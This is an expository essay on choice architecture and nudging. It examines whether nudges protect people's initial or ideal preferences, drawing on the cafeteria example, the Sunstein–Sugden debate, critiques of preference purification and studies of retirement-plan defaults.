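# Choice architecture and the standard of protecting a person's ideal or initial preferences

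## Choice environments, preferences and two ideas of autonomy

Choice architecture is the arrangement and presentation of the options a person chooses from. Richard Thaler, an economist, and Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar, coined the term in their 2008 book *Nudge*. Choice architecture includes the number of options, their order, the words that describe them, and what happens to a person who picks nothing. A choice architect is whoever decides these things, such as an official who drafts an enrollment form, a manager who lays out a cafeteria, a firm that builds a shopping app, or an AI system that selects which suggestion to show first. Much of the debate about choice architecture concerns autonomy, roughly a person's rule over her own life. People often judge whether an arrangement respects a person's autonomy by asking whether she ends up with what she wanted. That judgment depends on which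 of her wants count and whether it matters how she got what she wanted.

### Nudges, defaults and the lack of a neutral arrangement

A nudge is a feature of the choice environment that predictably changes behavior without removing options or much changing their cost. This definition is close to Thaler and Sunstein's, and it is broad. Sunstein (2017), in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, includes reminders, warnings, disclosure of information, default rules and appeals to social norms. Engelen and Nys (2019), in *Nudging and Autonomy*, use the word more narrowly, for deliberate changes that work through "a-rational" mental mechanisms, so just telling someone a fact does not count.

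Parmer (2022), in *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence*, objects that these stricter definitions assume people respond to nudges in a less than rational way. Whether they do is part of the ethical debate, and a definition should not settle it in advance. Parmer's own account relies on heuristics, which are simple rules for deciding on the basis of only some of the available considerations. An employee who takes the first dish that looks good enough is following such a rule, and a cafeteria that puts fruit at the entrance makes use of it. The account does not imply that this is a foolish way to choose lunch, which seems a good reason to prefer the broad definition.

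A default is the option a person gets if she does nothing. Parmer suggests that people stay with defaults because they follow another heuristic, which is to leave things as they are when they lack the information to make an informed decision. They may also read the default as a recommendation, or never get around to changing it. Engelen and Nys cite organ donation registration rates of 5 to 30 percent where people must sign up, and 90 percent or more where they must opt out. Changes to cafeterias have a smaller effect, shifting 10 to 15 percent of consumption patterns on average. Some defenders of nudging argue that a default as strong as the one for organ donors is too hard to resist to count as a nudge.

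No arrangement of options is neutral. A menu has to list something first, and a form has to have some consequence for the person who leaves it blank. In *How Nudging Upsets Autonomy*, Enoch thinks that nudging offends against autonomy, but even he accepts that there is no privileged baseline at which people choose free of such influences. Requiring everyone to answer removes the default, but the wording of the question can still affect the choice. Collins, in *Do nudges diminish autonomy?*, quotes the philosophers Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch, who in 2010 put "mandated choice" among the devices that counteract people's foibles without pushing them toward one option. However, *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025) cites the well-documented finding that people decide differently, on average, when asked whether to reject an option than when asked whether to accept it, even if the choice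 is objectively the same.

The influence can also outlast the single choice. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that any design expands some actions and constrains others, and over time shapes what people want. Some designs are still worse than others, and a firm cannot justify hiding its cancellation button by saying that the button had to go somewhere. But because every design influences people, critics cannot fault a choice architect merely for having an influence. They need a test that separates better influence from worse.

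### Initial and ideal preferences

The preference-protection standard is a widely used test that says a choice environment should protect a person's own preferences and fails when it leads her away from them. Thaler and Sunstein's formula, that a nudge should make choosers "better off, as judged by themselves", is a well-known version. Sunstein points out that the formula is ambiguous. It could refer to people's judgments before the nudge or after it, and to the judgments they actually make or those they would make with all the relevant information and no biases.

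The standard has two versions. The first protects a person's initial preferences, those she had before the choice environment influenced her, which Sunstein calls antecedent preferences. The second protects her ideal preferences, those she would have if she were fully informed, thinking clearly and in control of herself.

Protecting a person's initial preferences can conflict with protecting her ideal ones, even in a choice as small as lunch. Suppose a woman opens a food app wanting a burger, but would want a salad if she stopped to think about her blood pressure. The app lists salads first, and she orders one. Listing salads first protects her ideal preference but not her initial one, because it steers her away from the burger she came for. If the app listed burgers first, she would order a burger and the result would be reversed. For customers like her, who choose whatever is listed first,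 no arrangement of the menu satisfies both versions of the standard.

A standard based on initial preferences stops a designer from quietly replacing a customer's wants with the designer's own and then citing her contentment as a defense. A standard based on ideal preferences explains why it can be kind to help someone who is misinformed or tempted. Writers on AI assistants face the same choice. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) warns that assistants with access only to people's "revealed" preferences, those shown in their behavior, may serve short-term goals at the expense of long-term well-being, particularly where companies profit from quick gratification. *The Intercepted Self* (2025) asks whether an assistant should preserve existing preferences or encourage "legitimate preference alteration", and what would make an alteration legitimate.

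Neither initial nor ideal preferences are as secure a basis as the standard requires. The woman's desire for a burger may come partly from yesterday's advertising. *Libertarian paternalism and the problem of preference architecture* makes the point more generally: the social environment affects which preferences people adopt, as well as how they pursue them. Initial preferences therefore form before a person sees the menu, but not free of other people's influence. As for ideal preferences, Hausman, in a later essay, takes Thaler and Sunstein's benchmark to be the individual's "purified" preferences. He finds this inconsistent with behavioral economics, which teaches that people have no stable ranking of their options and construct their preferences when they face a choice. If he is right, there may sometimes be no fact, before the woman reflects, about what she would conclude.

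These difficulties concern whether a person has such preferences and how to find out what they are. Another objection would apply even if the menu's designer knew both sets of preferences perfectly.

### Success and deliberation

Applying either version of the standard means comparing a result with a preference, regardless of how the person arrived at the result. This fits a success-based idea of autonomy, on which a person is autonomous to the extent that she ends up with what she wants or is deeply committed to. On a deliberation-based idea, she is autonomous to the extent that she chooses by weighing reasons herself.

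Both names are descriptive labels, and the literature uses several others for the same views. Engelen and Nys come closest to the success-based idea. They examine four things Sunstein seems to mean by autonomy and conclude that the one he really has in mind is "successfully reaching your well-considered goals", which shifts attention from the process of deciding to its outcome. Hausman and Welch emphasize deliberation. They argue that a push that is not rational persuasion diminishes people's autonomy, by which they mean "control over their own evaluations and deliberation".

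Some similar distinctions separate different things. Engelen and Nys contrast autonomy, the ability to set one's own ends, with "autocracy", Kant's word for the self-mastery needed to achieve them. A smoker who sincerely wants to quit but cannot has autonomy without autocracy. Enoch separates sovereignty, which is having the final say over a choice, from non-alienation, which is living in line with one's deep commitments. Non-alienation is close to success, but sovereignty is different from deliberation, since the woman who taps the first salad she sees has the final say without deliberating.

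Vugts, van den Hoven and colleagues (2018), in *How autonomy is understood in discussions on the ethics of nudging*, measured how scattered the vocabulary is. They reviewed 33 articles, picked out 280 considerations about autonomy, labeled them with 790 codes, and grouped the codes under 61 broader ones. Out of these they formulated three general meanings:

- Freedom of choice refers to the availability of options and the environment in which people choose.
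- Agency is the capacity to deliberate and determine what to choose.
- Self-constitution relates to a person's identity and the goals she has chosen for herself.

The conference abstract *Which conceptualisations of autonomy are addressed in the ethical discussion on nudging?* uses the same three meanings and adds that self-constitution appeared less often than the other two.

The food app leaves freedom of choice intact, since the burgers are still available further down. Whether the woman exercises agency depends on whether she thinks before she taps. Self-constitution depends on whether eating for her health is a goal she has made her own. Deliberation-based autonomy is therefore close to what Vugts and colleagues call agency, and success-based autonomy overlaps with self-constitution, though neither match is exact. In *Individual Autonomy and Public Deliberation in Behavioral Public Policy*,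 for example, self-constitution includes people's ability to reason about their goals and identities, so it also involves deliberation, though at a higher level than a single choice.

Not everyone divides the subject in three. Schmidt and Engelen's survey of the debate uses freedom of choice, volitional autonomy, rational agency and freedom as nondomination, while Schubert (2015) treats agency as a value separate from autonomy. Two people who disagree about whether a nudge respects autonomy may both be right, because they may mean different things by "autonomy".

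### Two kinds of error

Critics who care about deliberation think the preference-protection standard goes wrong in two ways. First, it rules out influence that a person has reasoned through. Sunstein describes a driver, Jonathan, who likes talking on his phone during his commute. After a set of vivid warnings he stops, and he can no longer imagine why anyone would do it. The warnings violate a standard that protects his initial preferences. But if Jonathan thought about the danger and concluded that the warnings were right, he changed his mind as people do whenever they learn something. Teachers, friends and newspapers change preferences in the same way, and anyone who applied this version of the standard strictly would have to count them all as threats to autonomy. Sunstein does not say whether Jonathan weighed the warnings or only reacted out of fear, but they would violate this version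 of the standard either way.

A defender of the standard can appeal to ideal preferences instead, since a clear-headed driver would presumably put the phone away. This resolves Jonathan's case but not the general problem, which is that people can weigh reasons carefully and still reach a conclusion they would not have reached with full information. Under the standard, whatever prompted their reasoning then counts as a failure, even though they reasoned for themselves.

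Parmer extends the point to nudges that work through heuristics. Many heuristics are good rules to reason with, and a person can drop one when she sees a better way to decide, so she may reason well even while a nudge influences her. Engelen and Nys put less weight on reasoning. Borrowing from the philosopher John Christman, they ask whether a person would feel alienated from her new preference if she learned where it came from. They expect that she rarely would after an ordinary nudge.

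The opposite error is to approve of influence that gets a person the right result without her reasoning. In Enoch's example, you know that your partner is more accommodating after a good meal, so you wait until after dinner to raise the subject of the next vacation, and she agrees to the place you favor. Nobody has forced or deceived her, and she will enjoy the vacation more than anything she would have picked beforehand. Enoch still thinks the exchange falls short of respecting her autonomy, and he asks doubters to picture a relationship in which almost every exchange goes like this. He thinks the good result should come about because the choice was hers, but in this case it came about in large part because of the timing.

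Engelen and Nys think it is too demanding to require that people do the right thing for the right reasons. Someone with an important job interview has a good reason to get out of bed, but she gets up to stop her alarm clock, and they see no loss of autonomy in that. The example is weaker than it seems, because most people set their own alarms precisely because they have a good reason to get up, whereas the partner in the dinner example did not ask for the dinner.

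Engelen and Nys report Sunstein's defense that a person who had to make an active choice about everything would have little attention left for what matters most to her. This is persuasive for door handles but less so for health, insurance and pensions, where many of the nudges that people propose and criticize are aimed. Enoch claims only that nudging involves a shortfall in autonomy, and he leaves open whether causing that shortfall is wrong in a given case.

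### Three questions to ask of a case

The dispute is easier to follow if one asks in each case whether the choice environment protected the person's initial preferences, whether it protected her ideal preferences, and whether her own deliberation explains the result.

Deliberation is never the only cause of a choice. Enoch notes that the temperature of the room or a kind word from a co-worker might help a person resist temptation at lunch. His test asks what a good answer to "Why did she choose that?" would have to include. If an adequate answer must mention the layout of the menu, then her own choice does not fully explain what she did.

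The table applies the questions to four versions of the food app. In each, the woman arrives wanting a burger but would want a salad if she were fully informed and clear-headed.

| What happens | Initial preferences protected? | Ideal preferences protected? | Explained by her deliberation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salads come first, and she taps the top item | No | Yes | No |
| Salads come first; she stops, thinks about her blood pressure and orders one | No | Yes | Yes |
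| Burgers come first, and she taps the top item | Yes | No | No |
| Burgers come first; she weighs taste against health, unaware of how much salt they contain, and orders one | Yes | No | Yes |

The two salad orders get the same answers on preferences, and so do the two burger orders. Only the question about deliberation distinguishes the woman who thought about her order from the one who tapped without thinking. The answers to that question are less clear-cut than they look in a table. The woman who deliberated may have remembered her blood pressure because the salads were at the top of the screen, in which case the menu and her own thinking both help explain her order. Such a case supports Enoch's view that autonomy is a matter of degree.

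## The cafeteria and the test "better off, as judged by themselves"

The best-known example in the debate about nudging is a cafeteria. Thaler and Sunstein used it in 2003, five years before *Nudge*, in two papers on libertarian paternalism, their term for steering people toward choices that are good for them while leaving every option open. The cafeteria's director notices that customers take more of whatever comes early in the line. She has to put something first, so she needs a basis for choosing it.

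### From the layout to the diner's preferences

Sunstein and Thaler (2003), in *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not An Oxymoron*, give the director four options. She could arrange the food in the way she thinks would make her customers best off, arrange it at random, try to make them as obese as possible, or give them what she thinks they would choose on their own. Hardly anyone would defend making people obese or arranging the food at random. Sunstein and Thaler think the last option, which someone who dislikes paternalism would naturally favor, is often impossible. Customers who take cake when cake comes first and fruit when fruit comes first make no choice "on their own" that the director could copy. They write that if the arrangement significantly affects what people select, "their true 'preferences' do not formally exist".

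That leaves the option of making customers best off. Thaler and Sunstein (2003), in *Libertarian Paternalism*, acknowledge that this is paternalistic, but they think even libertarians should accept it because it forces nobody to take the fruit. The director still needs a measure of "better off". If she uses her own, and she values health more than her customers do, she imposes her ends on them, which is what many people dislike about paternalism. To avoid this, she has to take the measure from the customers, but she cannot use what they pick at the counter, because that varies with the layout she is trying to choose. She therefore needs a preference that does not depend on the layout. It could be what a customer wanted before he reached the counter (his initial preference), or what he would want if his reasoning were free of errors (his ideal preference). This leads her to the preference-protection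 standard.

In 2003, Thaler and Sunstein wanted "better off" to be measured "as objectively as possible", and they described inferior choices as ones that a person with full information, limitless powers of reasoning and perfect self-control would not make. In *Nudge* they kept these conditions and added full attention, but their stated aim was to make choosers "better off, as judged by themselves". An objective measure would let the director put fruit first even if a well-informed customer disagreed. The later wording seems to rule that out, and critics have argued ever since about whether it does.

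Thaler and Sunstein also suggest three options for a planner who cannot measure welfare directly. She could copy what the majority would choose if everyone had to choose explicitly, make everyone choose, or pick the arrangement that the fewest people opt out of. They admit that copying the majority is circular whenever the majority's choice depends on the starting point. Counting opt-outs has a similar weakness in the cafeteria. If few customers walk past the fruit to get to the cake, most may be content with fruit. But if just as few would walk past the cake to get to the fruit, the planner cannot use the count to choose between the layouts.

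Their most persuasive suggestion is more intrusive. The director could move the desserts to another part of the room, so that diners have to get up for one after their meal. On a standard economic analysis, this makes dessert-eaters worse off and nobody better off. But some diners would eat a dessert in front of them and could resist one across the room, and they might prefer the inconvenience. For these diners, "as judged by themselves" has a clear meaning because they already hold the judgment in question.

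### Sunstein's three categories

In his 2017 comment on the formula, Sunstein sorts nudges into three categories by the preferences people bring to them. In the first, people have clear initial preferences and the nudge helps to satisfy them. Luke has heart disease and wants to take his medication, but he sometimes forgets, so his doctor sends him text messages. Meredith wants to lose some weight without giving up the foods she enjoys, and new calorie labels in restaurants sometimes lead her to order lighter dishes. Edna, a professor, thinks that joining her university's retirement plan is a terrific idea but has not got around to it. Automatic enrollment does it for her, and she is glad of the help, as are Luke and Meredith.

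Sunstein compares such nudges to a GPS device, which finds the route to a destination the driver has picked. He calls this a paternalism of means, not ends. In these cases initial and ideal preferences agree, so it does not matter which the test protects. He adds that one could easily vary the cases so that the nudges failed the test. Luke's text messages would fail, for instance, if they led a patient to keep taking the medication despite having good reason to stop.

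The second category consists of people who have a self-control problem and know it. Ted smokes, wishes he had never started and has been unable to quit. When the government requires graphic images of disease on cigarette packages, he cannot bear to look at them, and he quits. Joan, a student, would like to drink less. Her university tells students, accurately, that four out of five of them drink twice a month or less, and she resolves to cut back. Sunstein describes Ted and Joan as both "planners", who have preferences about which of their desires to act on, and "doers", who act on the desire of the moment, and the nudge strengthens the planner. Because Ted and Joan welcome the nudge beforehand as well as afterward, Sunstein thinks these cases can count as a subset of the first category.

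The test gives the same result for Ted and Joan, though they changed in different ways. Joan learned a fact and made a resolution, while Ted, as Sunstein describes him, recoiled from a picture. Someone who cares about deliberation would want to know more about Ted before agreeing that the warning respected his autonomy.

In the third category, people have no initial preference, or the nudge changes the one they had. Thomas, for example, is a patient whose view of an operation depends on how his doctor presents it. Sunstein's cafeteria example is Gretchen, who eats high-calorie meals there, knows it and likes them a lot. After her employer redesigns the cafeteria to make salads and fruit the most visible items, she chooses those and likes them a lot too. Sunstein stipulates that she has no bias. She may just be busy and take the first thing she sees because deciding about lunch is not worth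 the effort.

Sunstein concedes that in such cases the test does not identify a single solution and the choice architect has to make some direct inquiry into welfare. He thinks the test still restricts the options, since the redesign would have failed if Gretchen had disliked the salad. But the restriction is weak, because she was content with both layouts. Sunstein finds it "not entirely comforting" that choice architects can pass the test by altering people's preferences, and he recalls the last line of Orwell's *1984*, in which the broken hero loves Big Brother.

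A more recent essay, Sunstein's *Paternalism and Behavioral Economics*, offers another way to defend nudging people like Gretchen. Sunstein distinguishes making choices (first-order agency) from choosing whether to make them (second-order agency). He argues that if people would rather not choose, respecting that wish is not paternalistic. This may justify sparing Gretchen a decision about lunch, but it does not determine which dish the director should put first.

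### One formula with two readings

Sunstein wrote his comment in answer to an essay by the economist Robert Sugden, who then replied to it. Sugden maintains that Thaler and Sunstein switch between two readings of "as judged by themselves", and that their book would have been less persuasive if they had kept to either one. On the narrow reading, the judgment is one people actually hold. This reading applies to people like Ted and Joan, who acknowledge that they are failing to do what they think best, and Sugden agrees that the phrase makes sense for them. On the broad reading, the judgment is the one people would make if they were free of error. This covers far more people, including those who are quite satisfied with how they eat, but the phrase then refers to a judgment nobody has made. Sunstein quotes Sugden as calling nudges justified this way "straightforwardly paternalistic".

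If the narrow reading is the right one, it matters how many people it covers. Sugden had conjectured that people do not commonly admit to self-control problems. To test this, Sunstein asked about 200 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, whether they believed they had an issue of self-control. He introduced the question by saying that many people believe they have such an issue, "whether large or small", and gave eating, smoking, drinking and saving as examples. Seventy percent agreed that they had one (55 percent somewhat and 15 percent strongly), 22 percent disagreed and 8 percent were neutral.

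Sugden replies that the question sets a very low bar, since one small lapse in any part of life is enough for a yes. He also points out that the opening words, "Many people believe", are themselves a nudge, much like the one that persuades Joan to drink less. He would rather look at how many people use devices that openly restrain them. One British betting firm with 2.7 million online users offered a "panic button" that locked gamblers out of their accounts for a fixed period, and gamblers locked about 3,000 accounts a week. That is roughly one account in 900 each week, or about 6 percent of users over a year if nobody pressed the button twice. This measure probably undercounts self-control problems, the opposite error from Sunstein's, because a gambler can admit to a problem and still not press the button. The two figures leave a very wide range for the number of people who would call their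 own choices failures of self-control.

Sunstein also cites surveys in which strong majorities in the United States, Britain, Germany, France, Italy and Australia endorse nudges toward healthy living. Sugden accepts these results but doubts that they show people want to be nudged themselves. A person may think nudges are good for others and accept being nudged as a minor drawback. Sunstein's main evidence against this is a study in which approval did not change when the description of a nudge referred to "you" instead of "people". Sugden notes that another study found the opposite.

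Sunstein and Sugden also disagree about the purpose of the formula. Sunstein says that he and Thaler openly embrace a mild paternalism and that the formula exists to "discipline" it, not to deny it. Sugden grants that they are open about it, but he points to a sentence in *Nudge* where they promise improvement as judged by people's own preferences, "not those of some bureaucrat". He also argues that if a GPS, which a driver chooses to use, is paternalistic, then so is a car mechanic or a gardener, and the word no longer means much. Whatever Thaler and Sunstein intended, the formula can discipline paternalism only if some of a choice architect's interventions would fail it, and it is not obvious how any could on the broad reading.

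Sunstein considers it "psychologically fine (often)" to suppose that people have preferences they fail to satisfy because they lack information or are biased. Sugden disagrees. In his view, a nudge changes the context in which a person chooses rather than replacing an earlier preference with a later one, and her preferences may depend on that context. For example, Gretchen may prefer salad at the redesigned counter and go back to high-calorie meals if her employer restores the old one. Her contentment at either counter cannot show which is better for her. To determine that, the choice architect needs a preference that stays the same at both.

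### Preference purification and the inner rational agent

Many behavioral economists assume that such a preference exists and try to recover it. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) examines this method, known as preference purification. The economist treats a person's inconsistent choices as mistakes, works out what she would have preferred if nothing had distorted her reasoning, and measures her welfare by how well that preference is satisfied. Infante and colleagues call this preference a latent preference. It is an ideal preference that must also stay the same across contexts.

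Economists have proposed several ways to purify preferences. B. Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel discard the choices a person made when something impaired her attention or her handling of information, and rely on what she chooses consistently in the remaining cases. Where those cases conflict, their method gives no ranking. Yuval Salant and Ariel Rubinstein write a choice problem as a pair (*A*, *f*), in which *A* is the set of options and *f* is the frame. In the cafeteria, *A* would be the food and *f* the layout. They assume that a person's underlying preference over *A* does not depend on *f*, and that her choice results from this preference and the rules of thumb that *f* triggers. The planner's task is to pick the *f* that leads her to choose in line with her underlying preference. Han Bleichrodt, José Luis Pinto-Prades and Peter Wakker estimate how strongly a person overweights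 losses and misjudges probabilities, and replace those estimates with the values that a perfectly consistent chooser would have.

Infante and colleagues accept that correction is sometimes uncontroversial. When energy companies sell the same product at different tariffs, customers who pick an expensive one have made a mistake, because everyone would rather pay less for the same thing. Price ranks these options independently of anyone's psychology, but most of the choices that interest nudgers have no such ranking. In a 1990 experiment by Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Thaler, students choosing between a coffee mug and money valued the mug at a median of $3.12, while students who already had the mug and could sell it valued it at $7.12. Owning a mug for a few minutes hardly seems a good reason to value it more than twice as much, but we still can't tell whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12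 is too low.

Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen ran a field experiment that comes closer to the cafeteria. They asked workers to choose a free snack for delivery a week later, from a menu that included apples and Mars bars. Workers who chose in the late afternoon, when most were presumably hungrier, were more likely to pick something unhealthy than workers who chose after lunch, even when the delivery time was the same. Being hungry today is a poor reason to want a Mars bar next week, but the workers' inconsistency does not show that the apple was the right choice. A planner who assumes it was is relying on her own view of what is good for them.

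The paper's central argument is a thought experiment about the cafeteria. Joe is an ordinary customer who chooses cake or fruit depending on which is displayed more prominently. SuperReasoner is exactly like Joe, except that he has all the relevant information, unlimited reasoning ability and perfect self-control. On Thaler and Sunstein's account, SuperReasoner's choices reveal what Joe really prefers. Infante and colleagues ask whether the position of the cake would affect SuperReasoner's choice.

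SuperReasoner's choice may depend on how the food is displayed. Infante and colleagues grant that a perfect reasoner would see that a cake's position has nothing to do with its value, so he cannot judge cake better than fruit because it stands at the front. But his reasons may not settle which is better. He knows everything about what fruit would do for his health and how much he would enjoy the cake, and there may be no correct formula for weighing one against the other. He shares Joe's feelings, so he is still inclined to take whatever is more prominent, and he breaks no rule of good reasoning if he does. His choices then vary with the layout just as Joe's do, and the director learns nothing from them. If a rational person must rank every pair of options, SuperReasoner would have to invent a ranking, arbitrarily if necessary, and it would be odd to call that Joe's true preference.

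Infante and colleagues conclude that preference purification depends on picturing a person as an "inner rational agent", a perfectly consistent chooser trapped inside a psychological shell that gives it poor information and carries out its decisions badly. Psychology explains the shell's errors, but nobody has explained how the chooser inside comes to have such orderly preferences. Infante and colleagues doubt that the chooser could be, as a defender might suggest, the slow, reflective system of thought that Kahneman and others distinguish from the fast, automatic one. They argue that the reflective system evolved later and seems mainly to assist the automatic one, so there is no obvious reason to expect it to produce a complete and consistent set of preferences by itself.

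The argument is strong, but it does not show that ideal preferences never exist. The example works because Joe's reasons leave his choice of lunch open enough for the layout to decide it. A fully informed diner with a severe nut allergy would refuse the walnut cake wherever it stood. Ideal preferences are probably clearest where people have strong reasons on one side, and least clear where the layout can change even a well-informed person's choice. This is a problem for a director who wants to use them to choose a layout.

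Some defenders respond by correcting preferences less. *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare* distinguishes actual, informed and ideal versions of the view that welfare consists in getting what one prefers, and defends the informed version against the inner-agent objection, among others. Correcting only a person's information avoids having to imagine her with superhuman powers of reasoning. However, it does not help the director with customers who already know that fruit is healthier and take whatever is in front of them.

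### A standard that does not depend on the diner's judgment

Daniel Hausman once defended preference purification against criticism. In *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges*, Hausman (2022) accepts that Infante and colleagues were right about Thaler and Sunstein. ("Econ" is Thaler and Sunstein's name for the perfectly rational person of economic theory.) He looks for a way to justify nudges without an inner rational agent, but still thinks correction is straightforward when a belief is false. In *Hamlet*, Gertrude drinks wine without knowing it is poisoned, and we can see that this was a mistake without a theory of her true self.

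Hausman's friend Mary is a harder case. She is a borderline diabetic on a diet who took a second helping of chocolate mousse at a dinner party and regretted it the next morning. She knew what was in it, and a change of preference is not in itself a mistake. Hausman prefers toast on some mornings and cereal on others without being wrong on any of them. Mary may say that her morning preference is the real one, but he points out that she could be mistaken about herself. She might be a lover of good food who has never got over an ascetic upbringing. If her friends cannot be sure which preference is the real one, a policymaker certainly cannot.

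Hausman therefore drops the requirement that people be better off as judged by themselves and relies instead on prudential rules of thumb, generalizations about what is good for most people. Fruit is a healthier dessert than mousse, it is good to be healthier, and mousse has no other generally important benefit over fruit. The director can therefore put fruit first, since that will probably help many customers and do little harm to the rest, who can still take the mousse. Hausman thinks such generalizations are a questionable basis for coercion but good enough for arranging a counter. By the same standard, Mary's second helping was a mistake because it was likely to harm her, whatever her true preferences were.

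Hausman credits Sugden with the objection that these rules need some account of what well-being consists in. He agrees that they are philosophically unsatisfactory without one, but he doubts that a benevolent cafeteria owner has to wait for it. His premise about the benefits of mousse is more open to challenge. People eat mousse because it is delicious, and the director and her customers might disagree about whether that pleasure is less important than a small gain in health.

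Hausman also thinks Sunstein retreats from the formula while defending it. Sunstein writes that "the lodestar is people's own judgments", then specifies that "the lodestar is welfare" and that people's judgments are a good if imperfect way to test for it. Sugden tries to reconcile the two statements. On his reading, choice architects must follow people's judgments, and the reason for this rule is that those judgments are usually accurate. Hausman thinks Sunstein takes back the first statement with the second, which treats the judgments of the people nudged only as evidence about their welfare. He approves of the change and thinks Thaler and Sunstein should admit it.

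Scoccia (2018), in *Paternalisms and Nudges*, had already argued that nudgers would be driven to this position. He thinks it is hard to say whether smoking or overeating is irrational, but he agrees with libertarian critics that Thaler and Sunstein fail to take seriously the true preferences of the people they want to nudge. On his view, they can defend their nudges only as prudential, not as a paternalism about means that defers to people's own ends. Since many smokers and overeaters do not share the prudent ends, this will often be paternalism about ends. Sunstein's comparison of nudges to a GPS does not fit such cases, because the nudge steers people toward a destination they did not choose.

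Hausman in effect accepts the position that Scoccia describes and tries to show that it is respectable. He may be right about gentle nudges with well-established benefits. But his standard no longer protects either ideal or initial preferences. A director who follows it may put fruit first even for a customer who wanted cake when she walked in and would still want it if she were fully informed and clear-headed.

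### Preferences people already have

In *What I Really, Really Want*, Engelen and Ivanković (2025) think critics have given up on true preferences too quickly. They argue that if such preferences do not exist, or nobody else can know them, it becomes hard to make sense of autonomy and authenticity. They look for the true preferences of real people, not of perfectly rational ones. They hold that some of the preferences people already have enjoy a special status, that satisfying these is good for the person, and that nudgers should try to find out what they are, despite the difficulty. In a blog post about the article, they give the example of someone who wants to live more healthily but is too sluggish to go for a run. If she is really committed to that aim, she is failing to satisfy a true preference.

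This answers part of Sugden's objection. A person's existing commitment is not hypothetical, and she can have it without a consistent ranking of every dish on the counter. But Sugden had already accepted that the formula makes sense for people who acknowledge that they fail to do what they want. He doubted how many such people there are, and a better account of their commitments does not show that there are more of them. It also does not help with Joe, who as far as anyone knows has no commitment about dessert that the layout could serve or frustrate.

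Commitments can depend on context too. A woman may feel fully committed to her diet in her doctor's office and think it slightly obsessive at a friend's birthday party. Anyone who says that the doctor's office reveals what she really wants needs a reason to trust her judgment there more than at the party. Sugden raised the same problem for Sunstein. The most promising reply looks at her conduct over time. If she returns to the diet after every lapse, plans her shopping around it and asks her friends not to tempt her, then her commitment holds in most of the settings she lives in, and it can count as hers without holding in all of them.

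A friend or a doctor could learn this much about her, but the cafeteria director would have to learn it about everyone in the line, and she can choose only one arrangement for all of them. If she puts the fruit first, she helps the woman on the diet but also changes what Gretchen eats, although Gretchen had no such commitment and was happy with her lunch.

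## Retirement savings under a default and under a required choice

An employer with a retirement plan can sometimes find out what its employees would have chosen under a different default, because it keeps records of their choices before and after it changed the default. A cafeteria director rarely finds out what her customers would have eaten under a different layout. In the United States, the usual plan is the 401(k), an account into which an employee pays part of her salary before income tax. Many employers add their own contribution, called a match. An employee has to sign up for an opt-in plan, while under automatic enrollment the employer signs her up and she has to act to get out.

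Automatic enrollment is meant for people like Edna, the professor in Sunstein's example who wanted to join her retirement plan but never got around to it. Researchers can use records from real plans to estimate how many employees are like her and how many would rather have kept the money.

### One company before and after the change

Madrian and Shea (2000), in *The Power of Suggestion*, studied a large health care and insurance company that adopted automatic enrollment on April 1, 1998. To join the retirement plan, employees who started before then had to fill out a form or make a phone call, choose a contribution rate, and divide the money among nine funds. The company enrolled everyone who started after that date at 3 percent of pay, and put all their contributions in a money market fund (a safe investment with a low return), unless they declined. The match, the contribution limits and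 the choice of funds stayed the same.

In June 1999, 86 percent of the employees who had joined the company in the year after it introduced automatic enrollment were in the plan, compared with 49 percent of those who had joined in the year before. These figures understate the effect of the default, because the earlier group had worked there about a year longer and employees in opt-in plans keep enrolling over time. When the earlier group had been at the company for 3 to 15 months, like the later one, 37 percent had enrolled. Automatic enrollment also narrowed the differences between pay bands, where participation had ranged from 13 to 68 percent and now ranged from 80 to 95 percent.

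The default affected how much people saved as well as whether they saved. At equal lengths of service, participants in the earlier group contributed 7.4 percent of pay on average, and those in the later group 4.4 percent. Counting nonparticipants as saving nothing, average saving across all employees rose only from about 2.7 to 3.8 percent of pay. Many of the people at the default rate of 3 percent would otherwise have saved nothing, but some would have saved more. Madrian and Shea calculate that if the default had only brought in people who would not have saved, about 53 percent of the new employees would have been contributing 3 percent. In fact 65 percent were. The additional 12 percent would apparently have joined anyway at a different rate, and most people who chose their own rate chose 6 percent or more. An employee who would have chosen 6 percent but stayed at 3 is in the plan, as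 she wanted, but saves half as much as she would have chosen to.

### Inferring preferences from opposite defaults

Each employee in these records faced only one default, so we cannot directly observe who would have made the same choice under the other default. Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, use data from the same company to show how to estimate how many employees would have. Their method relies on people who chose against the default. It does not require working out what a perfect reasoner would choose, unlike the preference purification methods that Infante and colleagues criticize.

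In their sample, 49.1 percent enrolled under the opt-in plan and 85.9 percent were in the plan under automatic enrollment. The 49.1 percent took the trouble to join, so they would presumably have stayed in if the company had enrolled them. Similarly, the 14.1 percent who opted out of automatic enrollment would presumably not have signed up on their own. If the two groups of employees are alike, we can add these shares together:

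- 49.1 + 14.1 = 63.2 percent of employees would make the same choice under either default.
- 49.1 ÷ 63.2 = 77.7 percent of these consistent choosers prefer to enroll.
- 100 − 63.2 = 36.8 percent of employees take whichever option is the default.

In general, if *Y*₀ is the share who enroll under the opt-in plan and *Y*₁ the share enrolled under automatic enrollment, the proportion of consistent choosers who prefer to enroll is *Y*₀ / (*Y*₀ + 1 − *Y*₁). The result depends on four assumptions:

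- Frame separability: an employee's preference does not depend on which option is the default.
- Frame exogeneity: the employees who faced one default are like those who faced the other, as if chance had assigned them.
- The consistency principle: anyone who would make the same choice under both defaults prefers what she chooses.
- Frame monotonicity: nobody is so contrary that she would enroll only if enrollment were not the default.

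The method does not depend heavily on the last assumption. Contrary employees would add equally to the number who sign up and the number who opt out, which would pull the estimate toward one half. If any exist, the true share of consistent choosers who prefer to enroll is higher than 77.7 percent.

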